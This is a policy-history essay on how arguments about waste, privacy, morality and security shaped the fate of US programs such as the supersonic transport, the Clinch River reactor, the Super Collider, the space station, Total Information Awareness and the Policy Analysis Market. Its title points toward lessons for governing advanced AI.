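# Which political arguments have stopped or sustained controversial government technology programs, and what this predicts for governing advanced AI

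## What is a political frame, and how can we tell whether it stopped a program?

Governments pay for technologies that many of their citizens want stopped. In the United States, these have included surveillance systems, weapons, giant research machines and research on human embryos. Opponents have called such programs wasteful, invasive of privacy or immoral, and defenders have usually answered that national security requires them. Most of these fights end up in Congress, which authorizes and funds the programs. Many of the same arguments now appear in the debate over advanced artificial intelligence.

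The anger of a program's opponents is a poor guide to whether the program will survive. In 2003 Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large databases for signs of terrorism. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which had also drawn long protest, expired in June 2026, but the surveillance continued. The House of Representatives backed the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator planned for Texas, in 1991 and voted against it a year later. Perhaps the kind of argument matters more than how angry the opponents are. To check that, we need to define each kind of argument and each kind of ending, and find a way to show that one produced the other.

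### Frames

Political scientists call a way of presenting an issue a frame. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more noticeable, in a way that favors a particular reading. With a complete frame, a speaker defines a problem, names its cause, makes a moral judgment and proposes a remedy, but many frames do only some of these. In Entman's example, American reporters during the Cold War presented civil wars abroad as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended US support for the other side.

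What a speaker omits can matter as much as what they include. Entman cites a survey on AIDS policy in which a majority of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. He also warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, since people with firm views can ignore it. The same caution applies to floor speeches in Congress.

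Four frames recur in fights over government technology, and a question about the speaker separates each from the others.

- With the waste frame, a speaker argues that a program costs too much, does not work or takes money from better uses. Would the objection disappear if the program were cheap and effective?
- With the privacy frame, the complaint is that the state can watch people or keep records on them without good cause. Would the objection disappear if the program did the same job without information on people whom nobody has reason to suspect?
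- With the morality frame, the speaker holds that the program is wrong in itself. Would the objection survive if the program were free, worked perfectly and watched nobody?
- With the security frame, the speaker points to an enemy, a rival or a grave danger. Would the case collapse if the danger went away?

People use the security frame both when they want strict limits on a technology because it could cause a catastrophe and when they want to build it before a rival does. Some arguments fall under two frames. "This database has never caught a terrorist" is a complaint about waste, but the person making it may care mostly about privacy. We can find out by asking whether they would still object to a database that did catch terrorists.

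Appeals to protect children are moral frames, because the people who make them rarely argue about price or accept trade-offs against other benefits. People can make such appeals about almost any subject. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) describes a hearing on a constitutional amendment to ban gay marriage at which Senator John Cornyn, who favored the ban, spoke about protecting children. His opponent, Senator Patrick Leahy, replied that the issue was states' rights. Neither man argued about whether gay couples should be able to marry. Leahy used a separate frame, about who should decide, which appears often in technology politics. The jobs frame, about who loses work if a program or an industry shrinks, is also common there.

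### How a program ends

Congress decides separately whether a program may exist and whether to fund it. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), some authorizing laws create an agency or program and set guidelines for it, while lawmakers use others to indicate to the appropriations committees how much funding they have in mind. Appropriations acts then provide the money. Repealing a program's authorizing law is the most direct way to end it, but that requires passing a new bill in both chambers.

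Letting an authorization of appropriations expire often does not end a program's funding. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* that Congress had appropriated $516 billion that year for activities whose authorizations had expired. The National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure* cites the FBI and NASA as examples.

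The annual spending bills give opponents a better opportunity. *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (Saturno 2023) explains that Congress has no obligation to fund an activity it has authorized. Members can therefore attach a rider that either bars any of the funds from going to a stated purpose or caps the amount. House rules generally forbid making new policy in a spending bill, so a rider has to take the form of a prohibition. In Saturno's example, the fortifications bill for fiscal year 1910, the chair rejected an amendment requiring that all material be made in America, then allowed it once its sponsor had reworded it to forbid spending on anything else. Members can waive these rules or fail to invoke them, and any policy in an enacted spending bill has the full force of law. Still, a rider is much better suited to stopping something than to designing a replacement. It normally lasts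 one fiscal year, unless the text makes it permanent. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* notes that, under the Antideficiency Act, agencies may not spend in violation of such a limit while it is in force.

Congress can also write a sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date unless Congress renews it. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues from the history of Section 702 that a sunset guarantees a real public debate in which the executive branch must take part. Section 702 let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order for each target. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Michigan Public (2026) reported that renewal efforts nevertheless failed and the power lapsed at the end of June 12. Collection could continue because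 the surveillance court had approved new annual certifications on March 17. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants tighter limits on the program, notes that these stay valid until March 2027 whatever happens to the statute.

Finally, an agency under pressure may retreat before Congress forces it to, by dropping, redesigning or renaming a plan. The Impoundment Control Act limits such retreats by restricting the executive's freedom to withhold money that Congress has voted.

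"Congress stopped it" can therefore describe very different events. The table sorts these events by what happens to the program's legal power, funding and work.

| Outcome | Legal power | Money | The work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminated | Ends, or has no funds behind it | Ends | Stops |
| Conditioned | Continues with new limits | Continues | Goes on within the limits |
| Cut | Continues | Shrinks | Shrinks or slows |
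| Migrated | Ends or falls idle under the old name | Reappears in another budget | Goes on elsewhere |
| Lapsed | Expires on its date | May continue | May go on for a time |
| Sustained | Continues | Continues | Goes on |

A single power can pass through several of these outcomes. Some surveillance provisions associated with the Patriot Act lapsed for one day in 2015 before Congress extended them with new restrictions. They expired again in March 2020, but the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* notes that they stayed in effect for investigations already under way. Labels can also mislead. The same service titled another report *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, although collection under Section 702 was still legal. Termination and migration are especially easy to confuse because they look identical on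 the day of the vote.

### Did the argument do it?

Suppose Congress ends a program after a year of speeches about privacy. The speeches may not be the reason, because opponents rarely make one argument at a time. Baumgartner and colleagues observe that an environmental lobbyist who will never yield on nuclear safety would still bring up the financial risks of nuclear power if that helped. When opponents use several frames at once, we cannot tell from the final vote which ones influenced it.

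Politicians also tend to pick the side first and the argument afterward. Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington State wanted to stop the Nixon administration from shipping nerve gas from Okinawa to the United States. The Pentagon gave up its plan to route the gas through Seattle, but Magnuson kept trying to stop the shipment. Most senators were relieved that the gas was not coming to their own states, so he stopped talking about danger and complained that the president had ignored a Senate resolution requiring consultation. The political scientist William Riker, who made the case famous, examined votes on related questions and concluded that the new argument won over enough senators to ban the shipment. Magnuson's speeches are not evidence of his own motives, because he had wanted to stop the shipment before he changed his argument. To judge whether the new argument worked, we need to know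 which senators were open to persuasion and when they changed sides.

The choice of cases can also bias the evidence. Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Washington: The Real No-Spin Zone*, repeat a warning from the political scientist James Druckman that scholars who look for a framing effect nearly always find one. Cancelled programs usually make better stories than programs that faced the same arguments and were funded anyway, so a collection of famous defeats will make whatever opponents said look powerful.

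Other things change at the same time as the frame. Cost estimates rise, a new party takes over a committee, or a contractor spreads work into more districts. According to the political scientist Bryan Jones, the members of Congress who switched sides on the Super Collider between 1991 and 1992 had not changed their underlying preferences. Growing national concern about the budget deficit had made them pay more attention to the machine's cost. The waste frame surely played a part, but it got much of its force from the deficit, and the same speeches might have failed in a year of surplus.

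Two kinds of comparison help show whether a frame stopped a program. The first compares similar programs that opponents attacked on different grounds. If two surveillance systems had much the same purpose and cost, and only the one attacked on privacy grounds ended, that is some evidence that the privacy argument helped end it. The second follows a single program through many votes, which holds the program itself roughly constant. The Super Collider reversal is informative partly because it happened within one Congress, so a general election cannot explain it. Neither method is an experiment, since programs always differ in ways that nobody recorded.

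The text of the law is a further clue, because Entman's frames include a remedy, and different frames call for different remedies. If worry about privacy decided the vote, we would expect the law to restrict records about people and leave the rest of the work alone. If cost decided it, the law should cut the funding, and few members should care about the data.

### How often arguments change, and how often policy does

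A random sample of issues guards against relying only on famous cases. Baumgartner and colleagues built one by drawing organizations from federal lobbying reports, with more active groups more likely to be chosen, and asking a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently. Between 1999 and 2002 this produced 98 issues with 214 "sides", meaning sets of people who wanted the same outcome. The team conducted 315 interviews, went back 18 to 24 months later to ask whether the arguments had changed, and tracked what happened to each issue over about four years.

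Reframing was very rare among the 98 issues. One was completely reframed, meaning that a new argument came to dominate the debate, and three were partially reframed, meaning that a new argument joined the existing ones. That is four of the 85 issues that had not already reached a conclusion, or 5 percent. Even the complete reframing had little to do with how well anyone argued. Telephone companies wanted Congress to abolish an old excise tax on phone bills, but when the economy weakened, legislators became unwilling to give up the $5 billion a year it raised.

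The interviews suggest why. The median issue had 19 prominent advocates, many of them watching for this sort of move by the other side. Organizations hire experts and gather data to support a particular argument. A lobbyist who returns to a congressional office with an entirely new argument also risks losing the trust of the staffer who passed along the old one.

Policy changed far more often than arguments did, although the status quo usually prevailed. Nothing had changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. Of the other 40, policy changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27. At least 36 issues, then, changed without a new frame. Money was a weak predictor. The better-resourced side won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the resource. The president mattered much more. In the study's statistical model, defenders of existing policy had an 88 percent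 chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance when it was.

These results do not show that frames are unimportant. The researchers studied whether arguments changed, and could not study how an issue first acquired its frame. Four years is also a short period. They accept that the death penalty debate shifted as coverage came to focus on wrongful convictions, but that took many years. Their issues ranged from Medicaid payments for social workers to trade with China, so they were not a sample of technology programs. The researchers also did not count greater attention to an old argument as reframing, so they would probably have classified the Super Collider reversal as a stable frame. For programs like the Super Collider, a new argument may matter less than which familiar argument has legislators' attention when they vote.

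The advantage of the status quo also depends on whether a program must be renewed. Opponents need a majority to end a program with permanent authority, but when a program has a sunset clause or depends on an annual spending bill, its supporters must win a vote to keep it. In June 2026, supporters of Section 702 did not find the votes in time, so the lapse does not prove that a majority had accepted the case against it.

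## Does calling a program wasteful end it?

Calling a program wasteful sometimes ends it, but this tends to take years, and by then the government has usually spent a billion dollars or more. Congress ended a supersonic airliner program in 1971, the Clinch River Breeder Reactor in 1983 and the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993 after debates that were mostly about money. A planned space station faced the same complaint and survived. All four programs depended on annual appropriations, so critics could force a vote nearly every year, but for a long time they lost those votes.

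The table lists the main votes. It counts members for and against each program, because a "yes" vote sometimes meant keeping the money and sometimes meant cutting it.

| Program | Chamber and date | For the program | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | House, 1970 | 176 | 172 |
| | Senate, December 1970 | 41 | 52 |
| | House, March 18, 1971 | 204 | 217 |
| | Senate, March 24, 1971 | 46 | 51 |
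| | House, May 12, 1971 | 201 | 195 |
| | Senate, May 19, 1971 | 37 | 58 |
| Clinch River | House, 1981 | 206 | 186 |
| | Senate, November 1981 | 48 | 46 |
| | Senate, 1982 | 49 | 48 |
| | Senate, October 26, 1983 | 40 | 56 |
| Super Collider | House, June 1989 | 330 | 93 |
| | House, May 1990 | 309 | 109 |
| | House, June 24, 1993 | 150 | 280 |
| | Senate, September 30, 1993 | 57 | 42 |
| | House, October 1993 | 143 | 282 |
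| Space station | House, 1992 | 254 | 159 |
| | House, June 23, 1993 | 216 | 215 |
| | House, June 28, 1993 | 220 | 196 |
| | House, June 1994 | 278 | 155 |

### The supersonic airliner

President Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic transport, or SST, in 1963. Britain and France had already agreed to build the Concorde, and officials feared losing a market that American manufacturers dominated. People doubted the economics from the start. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the 1970s book *Advice and Dissent*, Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, whose researchers had concluded that the program had no economic justification.

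By 1969 Boeing's plane weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice the original target. Its sonic boom, the shock wave that people hear on the ground all along a supersonic flight path, had grown with its weight. A panel led by the physicist Richard Garwin advised President Nixon to end the program. Nixon kept the report secret and asked Congress for more money, which it approved by a wide margin.

Another set of unfavorable official papers had come out before the 1969 vote on the supersonic transport (SST), but it made no difference. Senators Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson represented Washington, Boeing's home state. Both chaired committees or subcommittees that controlled billions of dollars for other members' projects, so they could return favors or retaliate. Half a year after the 1969 vote, the House kept the SST by four votes, and in December 1970 the Senate voted it down. An aide to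 Magnuson later explained that trading votes works only while an issue doesn't attract national attention.

Noise had made the supersonic transport (SST) controversial. For five months in 1964, the Federal Aviation Administration set off eight sonic booms a day over Oklahoma City, and more than 15,000 people complained. William Shurcliff, who helped run a physics laboratory in Massachusetts, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and sent newspapers maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes. The physicist Richard Garwin told Congress that one SST would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. In May 1970 Russell Train, chairman of the president's own Council on Environmental Quality, appeared with a colleague before Congress's Joint Economic Committee to warn that a fleet of 500 SSTs might damage the ozone layer.

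Other opponents attacked the plane's cost. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, published statements against it. The Transportation Department sent every congressional office a map showing the subcontracts its state could expect. The economist George Eads drew a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back.

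The chapter concludes that the environmental threat brought the SST to national attention, but that Congress withdrew support mainly because the plane looked like a poor use of a tight budget. The two complaints are hard to separate because noise limited the plane's market. The government had based many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land. Once Nixon's transportation secretary promised that there would be none, the plane had far fewer routes on which its speed was worth paying for.

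In March 1971 the House deleted $134 million for supersonic transport prototypes, according to the League of Conservation Voters scorecard *SST I* (1971), and the Senate refused to restore it. The House voted in May to resume funding, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Nixon congratulated the House on behalf of thousands of workers, in a statement held by The American Presidency Project. The Senate struck out the money a week later. By then the government had spent nearly $1 billion, and only the Senate's vote had kept the jobs argument from reviving the plane.

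### Clinch River

In 1982 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a paper calling the Clinch River Breeder Reactor "the SST of the Eighties". A breeder reactor turns a common form of uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, into plutonium, and so makes more fuel than it burns. The idea appealed to planners in the 1960s because they expected uranium to run short. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (1982) pointed out that these planners had also expected 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, while the Commerce Department now forecast 105.

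The reactor was supposed to cost $400 million, and electric utilities had promised $257 million of that. Their share was fixed, so taxpayers would bear every overrun. The League of Conservation Voters put the cost at $2.2 billion in its 1977 scorecard and $3.2 billion in 1981. A year later, Heritage put it at $8.8 billion, so much higher that the two estimates probably counted different things.

Opponents also argued that the reactor was a security risk because plutonium can be used in bombs. President Carter tried to cancel the project in 1977. He combined the security and waste arguments in a statement praising a Senate committee for avoiding both a rush toward a "plutonium economy" and the waste of another $1.5 billion. Congress kept funding the project. In 1977 the House rejected, by ten votes, even an amendment that would have made industry pay half of any further large overruns. The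 margins narrowed under President Reagan. The League of Conservation Voters recorded a November 1981 Senate vote that saved the reactor by two votes, and its 1982 scorecard shows the Senate restoring, by one vote, money that the House had removed.

A new set of opponents finally broke the deadlock. Henry Sokolski, who wrote the Heritage Foundation's paper against the Clinch River reactor and then worked for a Republican senator, Gordon Humphrey, recounts this in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (2019). He recalls that until 1981 the members of Congress against the project were almost all environmentalist Democrats, and Heritage supported it. When the foundation's research director called him in to explain himself, Sokolski asked why Heritage was backing a huge public-works project in the home state of Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, whom the foundation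 detested. Within two days the director had commissioned the paper. An executive at Combustion Engineering, which built conventional reactors, also helped in secret because he feared that the subsidies Clinch River needed would eventually nationalize the industry.

Sokolski may give his own part in the story too much weight. The Christian Science Monitor reported that a House committee voted 22 to 18 against the reactor, and that conservatives were already calling it a costly boondoggle. David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, had opposed it on economic grounds when he was in Congress. Still, the anecdote illustrates how dislike of a politician can create an opening for the argument that a program is wasteful.

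By 1983 supporters had only a financing plan left. According to the League of Conservation Voters, private investors would put up $1 billion and the government would guarantee all of it. Weeks before the vote, the Congressional Budget Office found that the guarantees would only raise the final cost. Sokolski adds that a leaked Energy Department film of concrete exploding on contact with molten sodium, the reactor's coolant, changed several minds. The Senate voted 56 to 40 to end the project, refusing another $1.5 billion after the country had spent $1.6 billion. Sokolski counts sixteen former supporters as the deciding votes. In *Scotched breeder reactor is costly project to close*, The Christian Science Monitor described the winners as an unusual coalition of liberals, moderates and conservatives.

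Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009), in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, judge that fears about the spread of nuclear weapons and doubts that breeders would pay mattered more than safety. The proliferation argument had been before Congress for at least six years without a Senate majority forming against the reactor, so it probably explains the standing opposition better than it explains the last sixteen votes. Research on similar reactors continued at Argonne National Laboratory until 1994.

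### Why failing projects last

The economist Linda Cohen told the journalist Anne Michaud that almost every reason for building the Clinch River breeder reactor had gone by about 1975, because electricity demand had slowed, uranium was plentiful and the reactor industry was no longer booming. The project lasted eight more years. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), by Cohen, Roger Noll and Jeffrey Banks, tries to explain why projects like this survive, using six federal programs: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels.

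Their explanation depends on when the jobs appear. Before a program starts, no district has jobs to lose, so legislators are free to ask whether the benefits justify the cost. Cohen and Noll (1983), in *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology*, even argue that commercial technology is a fairly unattractive way to hand out local favors. Once contracts go out, cancellation would put identifiable people out of work, while the savings would be spread thinly over every taxpayer. Officials have reason to hurry through the research and start building, because building means bigger contracts. If the results disappoint, they have reason to carry on anyway and find the program a new purpose.

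Cohen counted four of the six as failures, meaning that managers learned a project would probably not work and failed to change course. Losing money was not enough, since some research ought to lose money. The synthetic fuels program, an attempt to replace imported oil, is the plainest case. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, she and Noll wrote that the government's own studies had put its net benefits "in the minus billions of dollars". Clinch River did further damage by using up money for smaller breeder experiments that might have been worth doing. Sokolski describes a late Energy Department plan to borrow plutonium from the weapons stockpile and have the reactor replace it, which would have made Clinch River partly a military plant.

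The theory has an important limit. According to an article in The American Prospect, voting data show that small local benefits do not sway members, and that party and ideology matter more when a project is very large and conspicuous. Local interests matter most in between. This fits the SST, which was safe in 1969, when few people were watching, and in trouble in 1970. The program's origins fit less well. Questions about cost are supposed to matter most at the beginning, but in 1963 the government went ahead despite a bleak market forecast because it did not want to be beaten by the Concorde.

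### June 1993: the collider and the space station

We can test these ideas against two House votes taken on consecutive days in 1993, after the book came out. On June 23, the House voted 216 to 215 to keep the space station, a $25 billion orbiting laboratory, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. The next day it voted 280 to 150 to end the Super Collider, which was to occupy a 54-mile underground ring in Texas. The collider's estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion, and the government had spent roughly $2 billion on it.

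The debates over the collider and the station sounded much alike. Representative Jim Slattery of Kansas, who led the attack on the collider, pointed to a $300 billion deficit and told the House that the vote "in one word, is about money", according to *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics. The Christian Science Monitor found that the House's 114 new members were overwhelmingly against the collider, while senior members of both parties supported it. Yet the station was going to cost more than twice as much, so the size of the bill cannot explain why it won 66 more votes.

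Most of the members who opposed the collider but supported the station seem to have been Republicans. AIP's roll call on the collider lists 150 supporters, 85 of them Democrats and 65 others. Its roll call on the station, from a further vote on June 28, lists 196 members who wanted to end the project, 140 of them Democrats and 56 others. The House had about 175 Republicans, so they opposed the collider by roughly five to three and supported the station by roughly two to one. Democrats' votes differed much less between the two projects.

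This makes White House support a weaker explanation than it first appears. President Clinton formally backed both projects but worked much harder for the station. After it survived by one vote, NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, spent eight hours telephoning members, AIP reported, and on June 28 the margin grew to 24. A spokesman for one of the contractors told the Los Angeles Times that the White House must have been working hard. Absences on a Monday may also have helped. Lobbying like this can save a program when votes are evenly split, but Republicans had little reason to help a Democratic president.

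The spread of contracts better explains why the station survived and the collider did not. The station had three prime contractors and work in many states, and the aerospace industry was losing defense orders as the Cold War ended. Cohen had said in 1991 that the station's appeal was as a pork barrel. The collider's tunnel was in one state. But the dates do not fit a popular version of this explanation, in which states turned against the collider after losing the competition to host it. Texas won in November 1988. In June 1989 the House voted more than three to one against cutting the collider, according to Voteview's tally, and in May 1990 it authorized the project by nearly as large a margin. Concentration in Texas did not cause the worry about the deficit, but it left the collider with few defenders once that worry began.

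Sunk costs explain very little about which programs survive. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that opponents of the space station complained of an "orbiting boondoggle" that had already cost $11.4 billion with nothing under construction. They used past spending as an argument for stopping. Clinch River was about half paid for when it was cancelled.

The effect of foreign partners is harder to judge. Canada, Japan and the European Space Agency had signed on to the station in 1988, whereas the collider's backers never got the large contribution they wanted from Japan. That may explain some of the difference in the two programs' outcomes. It doesn't explain why the station later came so close to cancellation, since it already had those partners in 1992, when it won by 95 votes. Russia's entry in the autumn of 1993 is a better test. The following June, the station won by 123 votes in the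 same House that had nearly ended it. Other things had changed in the meantime, but Russia's participation gave members a reason to vote for the station that was unrelated to whether it was good value.

As a concession, Clinton had also ordered a cheaper redesign of the station. Its price in news reports fell from $30 billion in 1992 to $25 billion a year later, while the collider's estimate had more than doubled over the project's lifetime. A member of Congress who thought both projects wasteful could tell voters that at least the station's cost was falling.

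The Senate still supported the collider. Voteview records a 57 to 42 vote there on September 30 to keep it, and negotiators from the two chambers then put its money back into the final bill. In October a senior Republican on the House spending subcommittee tried to avoid a direct vote but lost, and Slattery won a motion to send the bill back with instructions to terminate the project, by 282 to 143 according to AIP. The Senate then accepted the termination. A program that needs new money each year needs the support of both chambers, so a majority against it in one can be enough to end it.

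### Where the argument runs out

People can agree that a program is wasteful without agreeing on anything else. Friedman and Galbraith could both make the argument even though they disagreed about what government was for. Environmentalists who feared plutonium and conservatives who disliked subsidies could vote for the same Clinch River amendment. The argument also suits the spending process, because an amendment only has to delete a sum. And it makes changing sides easier. A senator who had voted for Clinch River at $400 million could oppose it at $3 billion by saying that the price had changed, without having to admit that the project had always been a mistake.

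But calling a program wasteful often ends only one version of it. The Department of Homeland Security hired Boeing in 2006 to build SBInet, a "virtual fence" that would link cameras, radar and ground sensors along the Mexican border. The system ran late and performed badly, as Congress's auditors reported more than once. By January 2011 the department had spent about $1 billion to cover 53 miles of the border in Arizona, and the homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, cancelled the program without Congress forcing her to. Hardly anyone in power, though, had questioned the aim of watching the border, so better engineering was enough to answer the criticism. The department went on buying towers, mobile radar and drones, and in 2014 it gave another company a contract for a new set of fixed towers in Arizona.

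Something similar protects weapons programs. Missile defense survived decades of complaints about its price and test results because its supporters could point to an enemy. Supporters of the SST, the breeder and the collider had weaker defenses based on national prestige, energy independence and scientific leadership. In *Privatizing Public Research*, Cohen and Noll (1995) argue that the end of the Cold War was by then weakening the political case for federal research in general. They also note that the 1993 budget agreement capped discretionary spending, the part of the budget Congress sets each year. Under a cap, money for one program visibly comes out of another, which makes accusations of waste much more effective.

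Calling a program wasteful is a weak argument when the program is cheap. Critics of the collider needed four years to stop it, even with billions of dollars to save. A database or a forecasting tool may cost only a few million, too little for a member of Congress to present as a serious saving. In 2003, senators attacking the Policy Analysis Market, a small Pentagon forecasting project, first called it a waste of money but quickly turned to stronger arguments.

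## What ended two Pentagon projects in 2003?

The Policy Analysis Market and Total Information Awareness (TIA), a project to search databases for signs of terrorism, both belonged to the Information Awareness Office. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, set up the office in January 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser and a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, led the opposition to both projects, and both were gone by the end of September 2003. Wyden and his allies spent ten months attacking TIA as a threat to privacy, but they got rid of the market in a day, mainly by calling it immoral.

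### What the office was building

The theory behind TIA was that terrorists cannot prepare an attack without leaving records. According to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), DARPA wanted software that could search enormous numbers of visa applications, car rentals, plane tickets and chemical purchases for combinations that looked like preparation for an attack, and only then identify the people involved. The model was the hijackers of September 11, 2001, who had taken flying lessons without caring about takeoff or landing, bought one-way tickets late and with cash, and received money from abroad. None of these acts was illegal, but software might have flagged the combination. Private companies held most of the records, which covered almost everyone in the country, so the software would have had to search the records of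 millions of people whom nobody suspected.

People disagreed about the cost because they counted different things. The Pentagon's figure was $10 million for fiscal year 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* explains that this paid only for joining the parts into a prototype. All 16 of the office's research efforts, from machine translation to identifying people at a distance, came to $137.5 million that year, and DARPA requested $169.2 million for 2004. The prototype was three to five years away. In the meantime, researchers tested some of the tools on fictitious data and others, at an Army base in Virginia, on information about Americans that intelligence agencies could already lawfully use.

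The market was a much smaller project. The economist Robin Hanson designed it with a company called Net Exchange, as he describes in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. It was a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 35 cents, the traders as a group think the event has about a 35 percent chance. Such markets had done well at forecasting elections and printer sales, and DARPA wanted to know whether one could forecast instability in the Middle East. Traders would have bet no more than a few tens of dollars at a time on political stability, economic growth and military activity in eight countries.

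Traders could also have bet on combinations of events. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney 2004) reproduces an example from the project's website. A contract on the overthrow of the Jordanian monarchy costs 35 cents, one on the Iraqi government surviving the first month of a war costs 50 cents, and one on both events costs 30 cents. Dividing 30 by 50 gives the monarchy a 60 percent chance of falling if the Iraqi government survived the month. The remaining 5 cents of the Jordanian price covers the case in which the Iraqi government collapsed, and dividing 5 by 50 gives the monarchy a 10 percent chance of falling in that case. An analyst could use these prices to estimate how much a long war in Iraq would endanger an American ally.

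DARPA did not yet know whether any of this would work. In an early trial with real money, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades in a few days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then redesigned the market and got better results in the laboratory.

### Ten months of argument about privacy

The New York Times and The Washington Post reported on TIA in early November 2002. A defender of the project complained in the Washington Examiner's *Total Misrepresentation* that nobody minded until the columnist William Safire wrote about it. In *You Are a Suspect* (2002), Safire told readers that every credit card purchase, prescription, email and school grade would go into one government database unless Congress amended a pending homeland security bill. He wrote as if the database were about to open, although DARPA had only begun to research the software.

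Four days later a coalition of groups asked Senate leaders to stop the project, in a letter that the privacy organization EPIC (2002) published. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, pointed out that Poindexter had once said it was his duty to withhold information from Congress. It also drew attention to his office's logo, which showed an all-seeing eye on top of a pyramid, looking down on the whole world.

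Conservatives objected too. Dick Armey, the retiring Republican House majority leader, said the Pentagon did not need "that much information about who we are", according to the news report *'Orwellian' Data-Mining Program Draws Fire From All Sides*. In January the ACLU and EPIC signed a joint letter with the American Conservative Union, the Eagle Forum and Americans for Tax Reform, groups with which they agreed on little else.

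Wyden took the argument to the Senate floor on January 15, 2003, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *Office of Total Information Awareness* (2003). He talked about oversight, safeguards and the Constitution, and did not mention cost. His amendment, in *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (2003), restricted the project without ending it. Research money would stop after 60 days unless the administration sent Congress a report on TIA's spending, likely effectiveness and effect on privacy, or the president certified that stopping would endanger national security. No agency could use the system without a new law, except for military operations abroad and foreign intelligence directed wholly at non-Americans. Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, offered a competing amendment that would have confined even the research to foreign intelligence.

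Government Executive's *Senate moves to block Pentagon's anti-terror data mining effort* (2003) reported that the Senate accepted Wyden's version by unanimous consent. The measure became law in February with the deadline extended to 90 days. Because the engineers could keep working, it addressed concerns about privacy better than concerns about cost.

DARPA delivered its report on May 20 and renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness. EPIC's *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)* reported the change under the headline "Name Changed. Problem Solved." In June Wyden sent the head of the program detailed questions about privacy, and a month later he had not received an answer.

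By then the House and Senate had passed different defense spending bills. The House bill, passed on July 8, kept the research going and, like Wyden's amendment, limited only the use of the results. The Senate bill, passed on July 17, cut off all the money despite the administration's lobbying. Hanson, who had no reason to flatter TIA's critics, also attributes the Senate's decision to privacy concerns. When the Senate voted, hardly anyone had heard of the Policy Analysis Market. The privacy argument, helped by the Pentagon's failure to answer Wyden's questions, had already persuaded the Senate's appropriators to end TIA, but not the House's.

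### One day in July

On July 28, Wyden and Byron Dorgan, a Democratic senator from North Dakota, presented the market as the latest finding of their joint project to expose government waste. In the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan begins with the waste project and calls the market "a tragic waste of taxpayers' money". DARPA had spent only about $600,000, and the president had asked for just $8 million more over two years.

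The examples on the market's website made a much stronger impression. They included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. Dorgan asked how Americans would feel if another country's government ran a betting parlor on the killing of an American politician. Wyden acknowledged that DARPA thought markets could predict the future, and called the evidence sketchy, but said that an academic discussion missed the point, which was that "betting on terrorism is morally wrong". Unlike a complaint about waste, this objection would apply even to a market that worked. He also called the scheme "as wasteful as it is morally repugnant" and asked what message it sent to America's children.

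Wyden also argued that the market was a security risk. Anyone could register with a user name, and DARPA would not know who the traders were, so members of al-Qaeda might bet on attacks they were planning. Polk, Hanson and colleagues, who designed the market, explained in a short paper from June 2003, *The Policy Analysis Market*, that they had promised anonymity because the experts they most wanted might insist on it, and that only a bank would know the traders' identities.

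The Pentagon took the website down within hours and cancelled the market the next morning. In a transcript from that day, *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon* (Federal Document Clearing House, 2003), Dorgan calls the market "disgusting" and "obscene" because people could have bet on the deaths of American soldiers while soldiers were dying in Iraq. He also wanted whoever had thought of it to lose their job. The senators gave the cost only when a reporter asked, but Wyden's office still titled its press release *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste*.

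Newspapers were just as hostile. Meirowitz and Tucker (2004), in *Learning from Terrorism Markets*, cite headlines such as "Dr. Strangelove caught in bizarre betting parlor" and "Pentagon drowns in its own 'dead pool'". None of the headlines in their bibliography mentions money. Headlines are a crude guide to articles, but waste was clearly no longer the focus of the coverage.

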